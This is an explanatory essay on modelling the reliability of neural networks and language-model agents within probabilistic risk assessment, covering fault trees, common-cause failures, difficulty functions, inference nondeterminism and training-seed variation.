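# Hardware, Software or Human: Choosing How to Model the Reliability of Learned Components

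## What a risk model needs to know about a component

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines the failure probabilities of a system's components into the probability of an accident. Engineers use it for nuclear power stations, spacecraft and chemical plants, where the worst accidents are too rare to estimate their probability from past cases. The model requires a failure probability for every component, and engineers estimate it differently for machines, programs and people. Each approach rests on its own assumptions about why things fail, and such a set of assumptions is called a reliability paradigm. Neural networks are now used in safety-critical systems too, for instance to detect signs and obstacles in camera images. These networks are learned components, meaning parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. They fit none of the established paradigms cleanly, so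 anyone who includes one in a risk model has to decide which assumptions to borrow.

### From a broken pipe to an accident frequency

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, defines risk by asking what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The NRC dates the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975. NASA had started earlier but stopped. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a calculation early in the Apollo project gave such a low probability of mission success that NASA avoided this kind of analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

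According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the analyst first names the outcome to prevent, which for a nuclear power station is damage to the fuel in the core. The analyst then identifies the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a break in a cooling-water pipe, and estimates how often each happens.

An event tree follows each initiating event forward. It branches at each system that should respond, according to whether that system works or fails, and each path ends in a final state. The probability at a branch is conditional on everything earlier in the path, such as the chance that the backup pump fails after the pipe has broken and the main pump has failed. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the branch probabilities along each path, then adds up the results for paths that end in the same bad state. A PRA for the Space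 Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of these sequences.

Whole systems seldom fail often enough for an analyst to estimate a branch probability directly, so the analyst draws a fault tree for each system. The analyst starts with the system's failure, called the top event, and traces its immediate causes, then their causes, until reaching failures simple enough to have a record. These lowest-level failures are called basic events, and the analyst assigns a probability to each. An NRC training course, *Risk-Informed Regulation for Technical Staff*, describes a basic event as an equipment or human failure "for which we have data", a condition that is hard to meet for learned components.

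Two kinds of gate connect the events. An OR gate sends a failure upward if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate does so only if all of them occur. For two inputs A and B:

- OR: P = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)
- AND: P = P(A) × P(B, given that A has occurred)

When the input probabilities are small, the output probability of an OR gate is close to their sum. The AND gate accounts for redundancy in the calculation, and analysts can make serious errors there.

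### Two channels that each fail once in 100 demands

Suppose a boiler has two safety channels. Each one measures the pressure and can shut off the burner by itself, and each fails once in every 100 times that the pressure rises too high. The boiler explodes only if both fail, so the fault tree is a single AND gate with two basic events beneath it. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Should the pressure rise too high once in ten years, the boiler explodes about once in 100,000 years. (A design that needed both channels to work would have an OR gate instead, and would fail on 0.0199 of demands, almost twice as often as one channel alone.)

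Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities is valid only if the channels fail independently, and often they don't. A common cause failure is the failure of several components because of one shared cause, such as a design flaw, a maintenance mistake, vibration or damp. Stamatelatos and colleagues mention check valves that somebody installed backwards and nobody tested afterwards.

If one in ten channel failures has a cause that disables both channels, shared failures occur with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per demand. Each channel also fails separately with probability 0.009, so separate failures disable both with probability 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, roughly eleven times the probability for independent channels.

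| How the two channels fail | Chance that the second fails, given that the first has | Both fail, per demand | Explosions, with one demand in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | once in 100,000 years |
| One failure in ten shared | about 1 in 9 | about 1 in 925 | about once in 9,000 years |
| Always together | certain | 1 in 100 | once in 1,000 years |

Adding a third identical channel hardly helps when one failure in ten disables them all, because the shared failure probability stays at 0.001. In a starker example from Stamatelatos and colleagues, three parts that each fail once in 1,000 times will all fail together once in a billion times if their failures are independent. If just 1% of failures are common to all three (engineers call this share the beta factor), the figure becomes 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times worse. The same authors regard computed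 probabilities of one in a billion or lower as fictitious, and as a sign that the analyst has missed a more likely path to the accident.

### Per demand and per hour

A probability of failure on demand, such as "once in 100 demands", is the chance that a component fails on a single demand. It suits a relief valve or a standby pump. A part that works continuously has a failure rate per hour, λ, which the analyst converts into a probability of failure over a period t with P = 1 − e^(−λt). This is close to λt when the result is small.

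The same component can need both a probability of failure per demand and a failure rate per hour. Stamatelatos and colleagues print a sample of the Space Shuttle's data that includes a burst disk, a seal made to rupture at a set pressure. The disk has a 0.0000255 probability of failing to burst each time it is needed. Its leak rate is also 0.0000255 per hour, which gives a probability of 0.0055, or about 1 in 180, over a mission of 217.5 hours. Numbers in a PRA are often as uncertain as these. The sample lists no observed failures for the disk, and its rates come from historical data and from experts. The disk's entry has an error factor of 15, which by the usual convention puts the upper end of the plausible range at fifteen times the median.

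For standby equipment, a failure rate per hour can be converted into a probability of failure per demand. If an idle pump fails at rate λ and the failure goes unnoticed until the next test, the pump is unavailable on average for a fraction of the time equal to about λT/2, where T is the time between tests. With 0.00002 failures per hour and a test every 1,000 hours, that fraction is 0.01, so the pump fails on about one demand in 100.

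### How machines, programs and people enter the model

For a hardware component, a risk model uses a measured rate of random failures, which result from physical degradation and whose timing engineers can predict only statistically. The best evidence for this rate is the record of the same component in the same use, followed by records of similar parts, laboratory life tests, and, as a last resort, standard handbooks. Analysts usually assume that the rate is constant, which means assuming that early testing has removed the defective units and that none of the remaining units has begun to wear out.

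Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning that they result from a fault in specification, design or (for a network) training, and recur whenever the same conditions recur. Developers usually respond by applying increasingly rigorous techniques to meet a safety integrity level, a grade that corresponds to a target probability of failure on demand (*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, 2026). According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), civil aviation guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities, so hardware has a numerical limit on failure probability while software has a required level of rigour in its development.

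Risk models account for people through human reliability analysis, which estimates a human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a defined task in a defined context. The estimate depends on training, written procedures and the conditions at the time. Analysts take it from databases of errors per action or, where those do not fit, from expert opinion. They mostly model omissions, such as a technician forgetting to reopen a valve after a test. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise leaving out errors of commission, in which somebody takes an unforeseen action, because the possible actions are almost unlimited.

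### Why a neural network is hard to place

A neural network is code that runs on chips, and chips degrade, so some of its failures are random hardware failures. The code resembles ordinary software in that it executes the same arithmetic every time, but no programmer wrote down what it should do. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an ordinary component has a written description of its function, whereas the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. That set is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. A network may also learn a rule that nobody intended, as when one that told bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

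A network may also do what a person used to do. Pai works through an aircraft emergency braking system in which a network looks for no-entry signs on the airfield, a job that the pilots also do by eye, and its output feeds an alert to the crew. The fault tree includes the event that the network misses a sign, with a ceiling of 2 in 10,000 flights. Pai expects aviation regulators to demand of a learned component both the rigour they ask of software and the failure probability they ask of hardware. That probability is awkward to assign to a trained network that no longer learns. As Pai points out, such a network gives the same answer, right or wrong, whenever it receives the same input, so its failures are systematic.

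The National Academies found that learned components have significant error rates, and that their validity depends on assumptions engineers cannot check before deployment, such as the assumption that the training data vary in all the ways that matter in use. They also concluded that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because the statistical methods behind them discount rare events, which are the main subject of a PRA.

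Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) go further in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, arguing that component failure probabilities are the wrong starting point for general-purpose AI. Engineers can combine the failure rates of a power grid's generators, lines and breakers, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into such parts. A network's decision rules also change through fine-tuning, new releases and, in advanced cases, the system's own actions, so the analyst faces a "time-varying failure surface" instead of the fixed rate in a conventional model.

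Analysts can model a component in a PRA without describing its internal parts, so being unable to take a network apart is a weaker objection than it seems. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn against splitting a valve into its hundred or so parts, because data at that level hardly exist, and they model the valve as a whole. Analysts could treat a network the same way if it had a good enough record and that record remained valid. Change is the more serious objection, though it matters most for systems that somebody keeps updating or that can alter themselves, and less for a sign detector with frozen weights.

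Wisakanto and colleagues propose a structured way of judging risk when there is little history to count. An assessor works through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it can affect. For each item, the assessor holds everything else fixed and asks what harm would become possible if that item were as strong as it plausibly could be. The assessor then traces the route between the item and the harm in both directions, assigns the harm to bands of likelihood and severity, and records the assumptions. A workbook gathers the results into a report card. The bands are coarse, each spanning roughly a factor of ten, and the framework deliberately gives up depth for breadth, which suits assessing what a general-purpose system might do to society. For the boiler, a factor of ten in one channel's failure probability is a factor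 of ten in the frequency of explosions. The framework would therefore help an analyst list hazards systematically, but would give only a rough probability for a single basic event.

The difficulty remains much the same. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and concluded that classical PRA fits AI poorly without significant adaptation, because it assumes that analysts can specify failure modes in advance. Language models in open-ended settings can fail in ways that hide the error. The paper calls the 2025 framework robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is an author of both, so the endorsement adds little independent support.

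*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* takes a stricter position, arguing that nobody can quantify the novel failures of AI-based systems the way engineers have quantified failures of control equipment. Pai, however, quantifies one such failure. Much of this disagreement seems to come from a difference in scope, since a sign detector has one task and few ways to fail at it, while a general-purpose assistant has many tasks and many ways to fail.

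### The questions to settle, in order

An analyst adding a neural network to a fault tree has to answer five questions. The order matters because a probability is meaningless until the analyst has defined the event it refers to.

1. What counts as a failure? An event in a fault tree either occurs or does not, and "the network performs badly" is not an event. Missing a sign in one image is a different failure from missing it during the whole approach, and the two have different probabilities.
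2. Where does the randomness lie? If the same input always produces the same output, the chance has to come from somewhere else, such as which inputs happen to turn up.
3. Which paradigm's assumptions hold? A constant failure rate, a rigorous development process and a defined task in a defined context are different things to believe about a component. Some failures may suit none of them, because nothing broke and no instruction was wrong, and particular circumstances (triggering conditions) simply exposed a limit of the network.
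4. What do copies share? Every instance of a model version, meaning every running copy, has the same weights. Two boiler channels that relied on the same network would share its mistakes whenever they received the same input.
5. How long does the number stay valid? Retraining replaces the component, and the conditions of use can shift while the weights stay the same. Either can make last year's estimate wrong.

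## Defining the failure and finding the source of randomness

A failure probability is the number of outputs that qualify as failures divided by the number of demands, the occasions on which the component has to do its job. An error rate copied from a machine-learning benchmark can leave it unclear what counts as a failure or a demand, so two careful assessors could calculate different probabilities from the same log.

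### Writing the event down

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) does this well. It describes how BMW assessed its first system that lets the driver look away from the road. The system works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In the paper's illustration, the failure is that a sensor does not detect a pedestrian early enough for the car to come to a full stop, and the demand is one encounter with a pedestrian.

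The phrase "early enough" matters because a network that watches for pedestrians can report a person too late, as well as in the wrong place or not at all. The car can also take a wrong action, such as braking hard for somebody who is not there. Werling and colleagues count missing and late detections as one event because in both cases the car does not stop. Braking for an imaginary pedestrian needs its own event, since it endangers the people in the car behind. It happens when no pedestrian is present, so it cannot be measured per encounter, and a rate per hour of driving fits better.

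A system can violate a design requirement without causing a failure event. Werling and colleagues consider the requirement that a car detect every pedestrian within 50 m and locate each one to within 1 m. They write that no current perception system can meet it with certainty, and that intensive testing will always turn up violations. But a car that places a pedestrian 1.2 m from the true position will usually still stop. Counting violations therefore gives a larger number than counting failures to stop, and only the failures to stop belong on that branch of the event tree.

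The choice of demand can change the failure rate just as much. Suppose each encounter produces 50 camera images, and the network misses the pedestrian in 10% of all images. If those misses are the first five images of every encounter, the network may never fail to stop the car. If they are all 50 images in one encounter out of ten, it fails on 10% of encounters.

Language-model agents are harder to score. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Usually a script grades the result. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-ran the grading scripts of a benchmark of professional tasks on the agents' saved outputs. Some runs recorded as passes scored zero when the same script graded the same output again, and other scores changed in the opposite direction. They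 also sorted the checks inside each script by whether they test the substance of the work, the method, or only the packaging, such as a file's format. Whether a badly packaged answer is a failure depends on what reads it, since a person would probably open the file anyway but a valve controller would receive nothing.

Sediqin and colleagues leave out runs that ended because the account ran out of credit or the test computer died, since they want to measure the agent. That is reasonable for comparing agents. In a risk model, though, a server that is dead when it is needed means a missing output, and the analyst has to count it, either in the network's basic event or in a separate one for the server.

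Unclear instructions can make an agent look unreliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents three times on each of a set of desktop-computer tasks, then rewrote the instructions to state what the grading script would check. With the clearer instructions, the share of tasks completed on all three runs rose from 45% to 58% for an agent built on GPT-5 and from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some of the earlier failures, the agent had reasonably interpreted a vague request.

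### Which input arrives

Once the failure is defined, the analyst can ask why it happens on one demand and not on another. Chance can enter through the input the environment supplies, through any randomness in how the software selects its output, and through training, which could have produced a different network.

The difficulty function separates the first two for a given trained model. Written θ(x), it is the probability that the model fails on one particular input x, across repeated runs on that input. The failure probability per demand is the mean of θ over the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs and conditions that the component meets in use. If p(x) is the probability that a demand brings input x, then:

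P(failure) = Σ p(x) θ(x), summed over all inputs x

Suppose a network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in clear weather and one in 10 in fog. If 1% of encounters happen in fog, it misses 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00199 of pedestrians, or about one in 500. If 10% happen in fog, it misses about one in 90. The network is the same in both cases, so a failure probability is incomplete without an operational profile.

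The analyst decides what counts as one input. If x is the exact set of pixels and the network always gives the same answer to the same pixels, θ(x) is either 0 or 1, and the failure probability is the share of demands for which θ(x) is 1. If x is "a pedestrian in fog", θ(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because many different images fit that description.

Details that the description leaves open can matter a lot. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 small language models on 2,365 multiple-choice science questions. Each model answered every question under 32 configurations, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples in the prompt. One model's accuracy varied by 26 percentage points across the configurations. The paper also measured how well a single configuration shows which questions are hard for a model, on a scale where 1 is perfect. No model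 scored above 0.65 with a single configuration, though two reached 0.95 or more with all 32 combined. Someone who tests each question in only one configuration therefore learns how hard it is in that configuration, but much less about how hard it is in general.

### Two networks with the same average

Suppose an erratic network fails on 1% of runs whatever the input, while a network with a blind spot always fails on a particular 1% of inputs and never on the rest. Both would score 99% on an ordinary accuracy test.

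| | Erratic network | Network with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty function | 0.01 for every input | 1 for 1% of inputs, 0 for the rest |
| Average failure probability | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| A second try fails, given that the first did | 1 in 100 | certain |
| Both tries fail | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| At least two of three tries fail | about 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 100 |

The difference comes from how much θ varies between inputs. If separate runs on the same input are independent, the chance that two runs both fail is the mean of θ², which equals the square of the mean plus the variance:

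P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

For the erratic network the variance is zero, which leaves 0.0001. For the network with a blind spot the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so the total is back to 0.01. The same calculation applies to two different models given the same input, except that their difficulty functions may differ. A retry also requires a way to detect the first failure. Without one, a majority vote over three runs can replace the retry, but it gives no protection against the blind spot either.

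Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, because it does not distinguish an agent that fails on specific tasks from one that fails equally often at random. One of their twelve measures, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task it passes half the time scores 0. The erratic network scores 0.96 on this measure, and the network with a blind spot scores 1.

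That ranking makes sense if engineers can find the blind spot, because they can then keep the component away from those inputs or add another safeguard there. The ranking is the wrong way round for an analyst who wants credit for a retry in a fault tree, so an outcome-consistency score should not go into a risk model as though it were a reliability.

### What repeated trials show

Real models lie between the two extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined language models making many attempts at mathematics problems. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as it should if the attempts are independent. Averaged over all the problems, it shrinks far more slowly, as a power law. The difficulty function explains this, because on some problems the model has a tiny chance of success per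 attempt, and those problems come to dominate the average as the easier ones are solved.

If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the average chance of failing k times in a row would be 1/(k + 1). Half of all first attempts would fail, and it would take nine attempts to reduce the failure probability to one in 10 and 99 to reduce it to one in 100. If every problem instead had a success rate of one half, seven attempts would be enough to get below one in 100.

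Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' results on desktop tasks show the same pattern. Their GPT-5 agent succeeded on about 58% of single runs. Over ten runs, it solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% every time, so it failed all ten runs on about 22% of them. If each run had an independent 58% chance of success on every task, the agent would have solved nearly all the tasks at least once and fewer than 1% every time.

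The agent could also retry up to five times without being told what had gone wrong. If each try had succeeded independently with the same probability, six tries would have raised success from 58% to over 99%, but it rose only to about 65%. Retries with feedback on the mistake reached 73%, and a single run with clearer instructions reached 68%, more than the retries without feedback. Multiplying the 42% failure rate by itself for each retry would have underestimated the final failure probability by a factor of about 60.

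Sediqin and colleagues ran each task five times and split the variance of the scores into variance between tasks and variance between runs of the same task. For one agent these were 0.143 and 0.040, so 78% of the variance came from differences between tasks. Where scores are close to pass or fail, the variance between tasks is roughly the variance of θ, which makes retries help less than expected. The variance between runs still mattered, since the agent failed at least once on half of the tasks it ever passed.

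*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, sorted into tiers by the route the agent should take. In the tier where the agent should divert, 11 of 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of tasks. An agent could score zero on this measure because it fails consistently or because it succeeds erratically at a low rate. GPT-6 Astra's result in the tier where the agent should stop is less ambiguous, because the share of tasks it solved on every attempt equalled the share it solved at least once. It therefore solved each task on either all three attempts or none.

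The newest evidence comes from *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 text and image questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the same five models averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on all four tries. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and got 92.4% of families entirely right.

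The drop from 97.8% to 92.4% is smaller than chance alone would produce. If errors fell at random over the answers, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶), so the errors must cluster. About one family in 13 contains at least one error, and such a family has on average between four and five wrong answers out of 16. Random errors would put barely more than one in each. All five leading models solved every family at least once, so even the families with errors are not beyond them. In terms of the difficulty function, θ is close to 0 for most inputs and intermediate for a few.

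None of these percentages is a failure probability for any real use. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model in a test panel got it wrong in four tries, so their set contains a far higher share of troublesome inputs than ordinary use would. The shape of the difficulty function is more likely to carry over to a risk model than its average.

### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

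Some learned components have no deliberate randomness. For example, a typical image classifier computes a score for each category and reports the category with the highest score. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely token. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

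In practice, a language model run at temperature zero often gives different outputs for the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports an experiment in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the texts diverged from there.

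The cause lies in how computers add. They store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ gives 0 if the computer adds the 0.1 first and 0.1 if it adds it last. For the calculations a language model uses, Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that results vary because the many parallel cores of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order. Its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, and every result was identical to the last bit.

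A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The batch size determines how the chip divides up the additions, and therefore their order. Changing the order changes the results slightly, which is enough to tip the choice between two tokens that are almost equally likely. For one user, then, the randomness in an answer comes from how many other people are using the service.

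Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a separate speed test, the improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported reducing the average slowdown to about 34%.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, like batch size, the number and version of the graphics chips change a model's responses at temperature zero. It reports the largest effect in models that reason at length before answering, because an early rounding difference can change all the reasoning that follows. A failure probability measured on one server may therefore be slightly wrong for another that runs the same weights.

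For agents, the effect accumulates over many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of software-repair tasks. Scores from a single run per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked, and the standard deviation stayed above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to follow different strategies.

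Removing this randomness does not make a component more reliable. Suppose the erratic network runs on a fully deterministic server that starts its random-number generator from the same number, called a seed, for every request. Each input now gets one fixed answer, which is right for about 99% of inputs and wrong for the rest. The average failure probability is unchanged, but the network now has a blind spot, and retrying a failed input gives the same wrong answer. The LMSYS software avoids this problem by letting the operator set a seed for each request, so a retry can use a new seed and engineers can still reproduce any output.

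Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made token choice deterministic in three open models by setting the temperature to zero and using calculations that do not depend on the batch. The share of tasks solved on all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. Each model still solved noticeably fewer tasks on all three runs than on an average run, so something other than token choice was varying, most likely the agent's computer environment. In a separate test, cosmetic changes to that environment cut the share of tasks Claude solved on all three runs from 61% to 56%.

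### One training run out of many

Training starts from random parameter values and takes the data in a random order. A seed fixes both, so changing the seed produces a different network from the same training procedure. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied how much such networks differ. They took five sizes of an existing family of language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and trained each with nine new seeds. Including the originals, this gave ten networks per size and fifty in all.

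Networks trained with the same recipe and different seeds had nearly the same average accuracy, but they often answered individual questions differently. The researchers measured agreement between networks' answers to multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Between networks that differed only in their seeds, kappa settled at about 0.5. If there are four options and the networks choose each about equally often, that means two networks gave the same answer to roughly 62% of questions.

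Two of the fifty networks were outliers. Both had 410 million parameters, and their accuracy on at least one task was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both also showed sudden spikes in their training error, which developers could look for as a warning. These models are tiny by current standards, and it is uncertain whether seeds matter as much for the largest ones, since hardly anybody can afford to train such a model ten times.

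D'Amour and colleagues had earlier called the problem underspecification, in work that *PolyPythias* cites. The training data and procedure leave many different networks equally acceptable, and those networks can behave differently on inputs the developers did not test.

### Chance and ignorance

Engineers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the analyst's ignorance. More data can reduce only the epistemic kind. Werling and colleagues treat a pedestrian stepping into the lane as aleatoric, because studying pedestrians does not make the event rarer. They treat the exact diameter of the car's wheels as epistemic, because it is uncertain when the car starts but measurements soon establish it.

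A single failure probability involves both kinds. In their three-sensor example, Werling and colleagues treat each missed pedestrian as a chance event and the probability of a miss as something the analyst does not know exactly. The sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters, which gives estimates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. Even the sensor with no misses therefore gets a failure probability of about one in 1,000. More encounters would make these estimates more precise, but the number needed grows quickly as the probability shrinks.

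The arrival of inputs and the sampling of outputs usually count as chance, because each demand involves a new draw. The training seed, the third source of randomness, is fixed once before deployment and affects every later demand. Variation between seeds is therefore uncertainty about which network the operator has, and it does not average out over that network's demands.

Suppose a training procedure produces a good network 90% of the time and a poor one otherwise. The good network fails on a pedestrian with probability 0.001 and the poor one with probability 0.01, so the average is 0.0019. A car maker installs one network in its whole fleet, which meets 10,000 pedestrians. The expected number of failures is 10 if the network is good and 100 if it is poor, and the average of 19 matches neither case. If each car had its own separately trained network, the total would be close to 19, but manufacturers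 have good reasons not to do this, including the cost of testing every network.

Tests on other networks trained the same way show how much seeds matter in general, but only tests on the installed network can show whether it is a good one. Those tests would be fairly quick here, because a good network would miss about one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters and a poor one about ten.

The same issue can arise when inputs repeat. Suppose the airfield sign detector that Pai analysed always misses the signs at one airport in 100. For a flight to a randomly chosen airport, the 1% probability of a miss comes from the random choice. For an airline that flies to the same airport every day, the 1% reflects ignorance about whether that airport is the bad one, and the detector will miss the signs either on every flight, starting with the first, or on none.

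The distinction between the two kinds matters over many demands, but not for a single one. Werling and colleagues say that the line between them can be hard to draw, and that drawing it is not crucial because probability theory handles both. That is right for the next pedestrian, where only the average failure probability of 0.0019 matters. A simulation of many demands should draw one failure probability for the network, keep it for every demand in a simulated lifetime of the fleet, and then draw again for the next lifetime. If it draws a new value for every demand, it will produce about 19 failures in each lifetime and never show the 100 failures that one fleet in ten would have.

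## Treating the network as hardware

An analyst whose fault tree already contains valves and pressure sensors will find it easiest to enter a neural network the same way, with a failure rate and a test interval. The arithmetic takes a few lines, but each line depends on a physical fact about machines, and several of those facts do not hold for a network.

### One failure per million hours, one test per year

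Engineers check idle safety equipment, such as a shutdown valve, with periodic proof tests. At a time t after a test, a valve with failure rate λ has failed with probability of about λt. If tests are τ apart, the average probability is λτ/2, as for the idle pump in the first section. With one failure per million hours and a test every 8,760 hours, the average is 0.00438, or about 4.4 failures in 1,000 demands. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* explains that this average does not depend on how often demands arrive.

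Two independent valves have both failed at time t with probability (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3. Simply squaring 0.00438 gives a result a quarter too low, because valves tested on the same day are also at their least reliable on the same day. The beta factor β, the share of failures common to both valves, adds a term that redundancy cannot reduce:

| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | With λ = 1 per million hours and a yearly test |
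|---|---|---|
| One valve | λτ/2 | 0.00438 (about 1 in 230) |
| Two independent valves | (λτ)²/3 | 0.0000256 (about 1 in 39,000) |
| Two valves, β = 5% | βλτ/2 + [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 | 0.000242 (about 1 in 4,100) |

In the last row the shared term is 0.000219, about 90% of the total. So the result depends mostly on β, which analysts usually know less well than λ.

For λ they can pool the records of many similar units. The *PDS Data Handbook* (2021), for example, lists failure rates from field experience and separates some sensors by size, measuring principle and the process they serve. There is less evidence for β. According to *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, a study of Norwegian oil and gas installations, hardly any industry except nuclear power has investigated β systematically. To help fill that gap, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) published beta factors based on operating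 experience in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*.

### Applying the formulas to a network

Pooling works because one valve of a given type is much like another. Suppose 10,000 cars run the same network for a year. They count as one unit that has met many demands, not as 10,000 units. We can learn from their record how that network behaves on those roads, but very little about the next network. The closest equivalent to a population of similar units is a set of networks trained by the same recipe with different seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small language models this way, and the models often disagreed on individual questions.

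A beta factor measured on hardware, such as 5% for valves, does not apply to the network either. Two channels that run the same weights on the same image make the same mistakes, so their β is 1.

Frozen weights meet one assumption, a constant failure rate, better than a valve does, because they cannot corrode or wear out. Engineers have to keep hardware failure rates constant by burn-in (running new units until the defective ones fail) and by replacing parts before they wear out. Yet only two of the safety standards compared in Schäbe's *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (2025) mention burn-in.

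But a constant rate also requires constant conditions. Schäbe describes two ways new conditions can invalidate a failure rate. A heavier mechanical load changes the probability of failure. High voltage from a railway's power supply destroys an unprotected circuit at once, so no probability measured in the laboratory applies any longer. Both can happen to networks. More fog raises the rate at which a network misses pedestrians, while a replacement camera that delivers its colour channels in a different order might make the network miss nearly all of them.

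The analogy fails completely for proof testing. When a test finds a jammed valve, a mechanic fits a new one and the probability of failure drops back to zero. Testing monthly instead of yearly divides the valve's average probability of failure on demand, 0.00438, by twelve. A network's probability of missing a pedestrian doesn't change over time, so testing more often doesn't reduce it. If a test finds a missed pedestrian, reinstalling the same weights reproduces the miss, and retraining produces a different network with no record of its own. The term λτ/2 accounts for the time a fault stays hidden after it appears, but a network's faults are there from the start.

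### Random and systematic failures

Faults of this sort cause systematic failures. Under IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, a failure is systematic if only a change to the design, the process or the documentation can remove its cause. ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, has much the same definition.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, first published in 2023, Heidy Khlaaf argues against applying hardware methods to AI because they measure random failures, while software failures are systematic. Hardware analysis works, Khlaaf argues, because engineers know what each part should do and have measured how often it fails and how long a repair takes. Software errors come from the design. If two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same moment, the error will recur whenever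 the timing does. Khlaaf holds that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not uncover the design problems responsible. Machine learning is harder still, because the systems are larger and their behaviour looks less predictable.

Of these two objections, the one about infeasibility is overstated. A failure probability requires only that demands arrive at random, not that the component wears out, so a network with a fixed blind spot can still fail on 1% of them. Schäbe makes the same point about hardware, where a systematic fault causes a failure at a random time because its trigger arrives at a random time. Schäbe also supports Khlaaf in part, since some systematic failures fit no probabilistic model, and quantifying how far they distort a calculated probability seems impossible.

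The objection about design problems is harder to answer, because an analyst can know that a network misses one pedestrian in 500 without knowing that fog is the reason.

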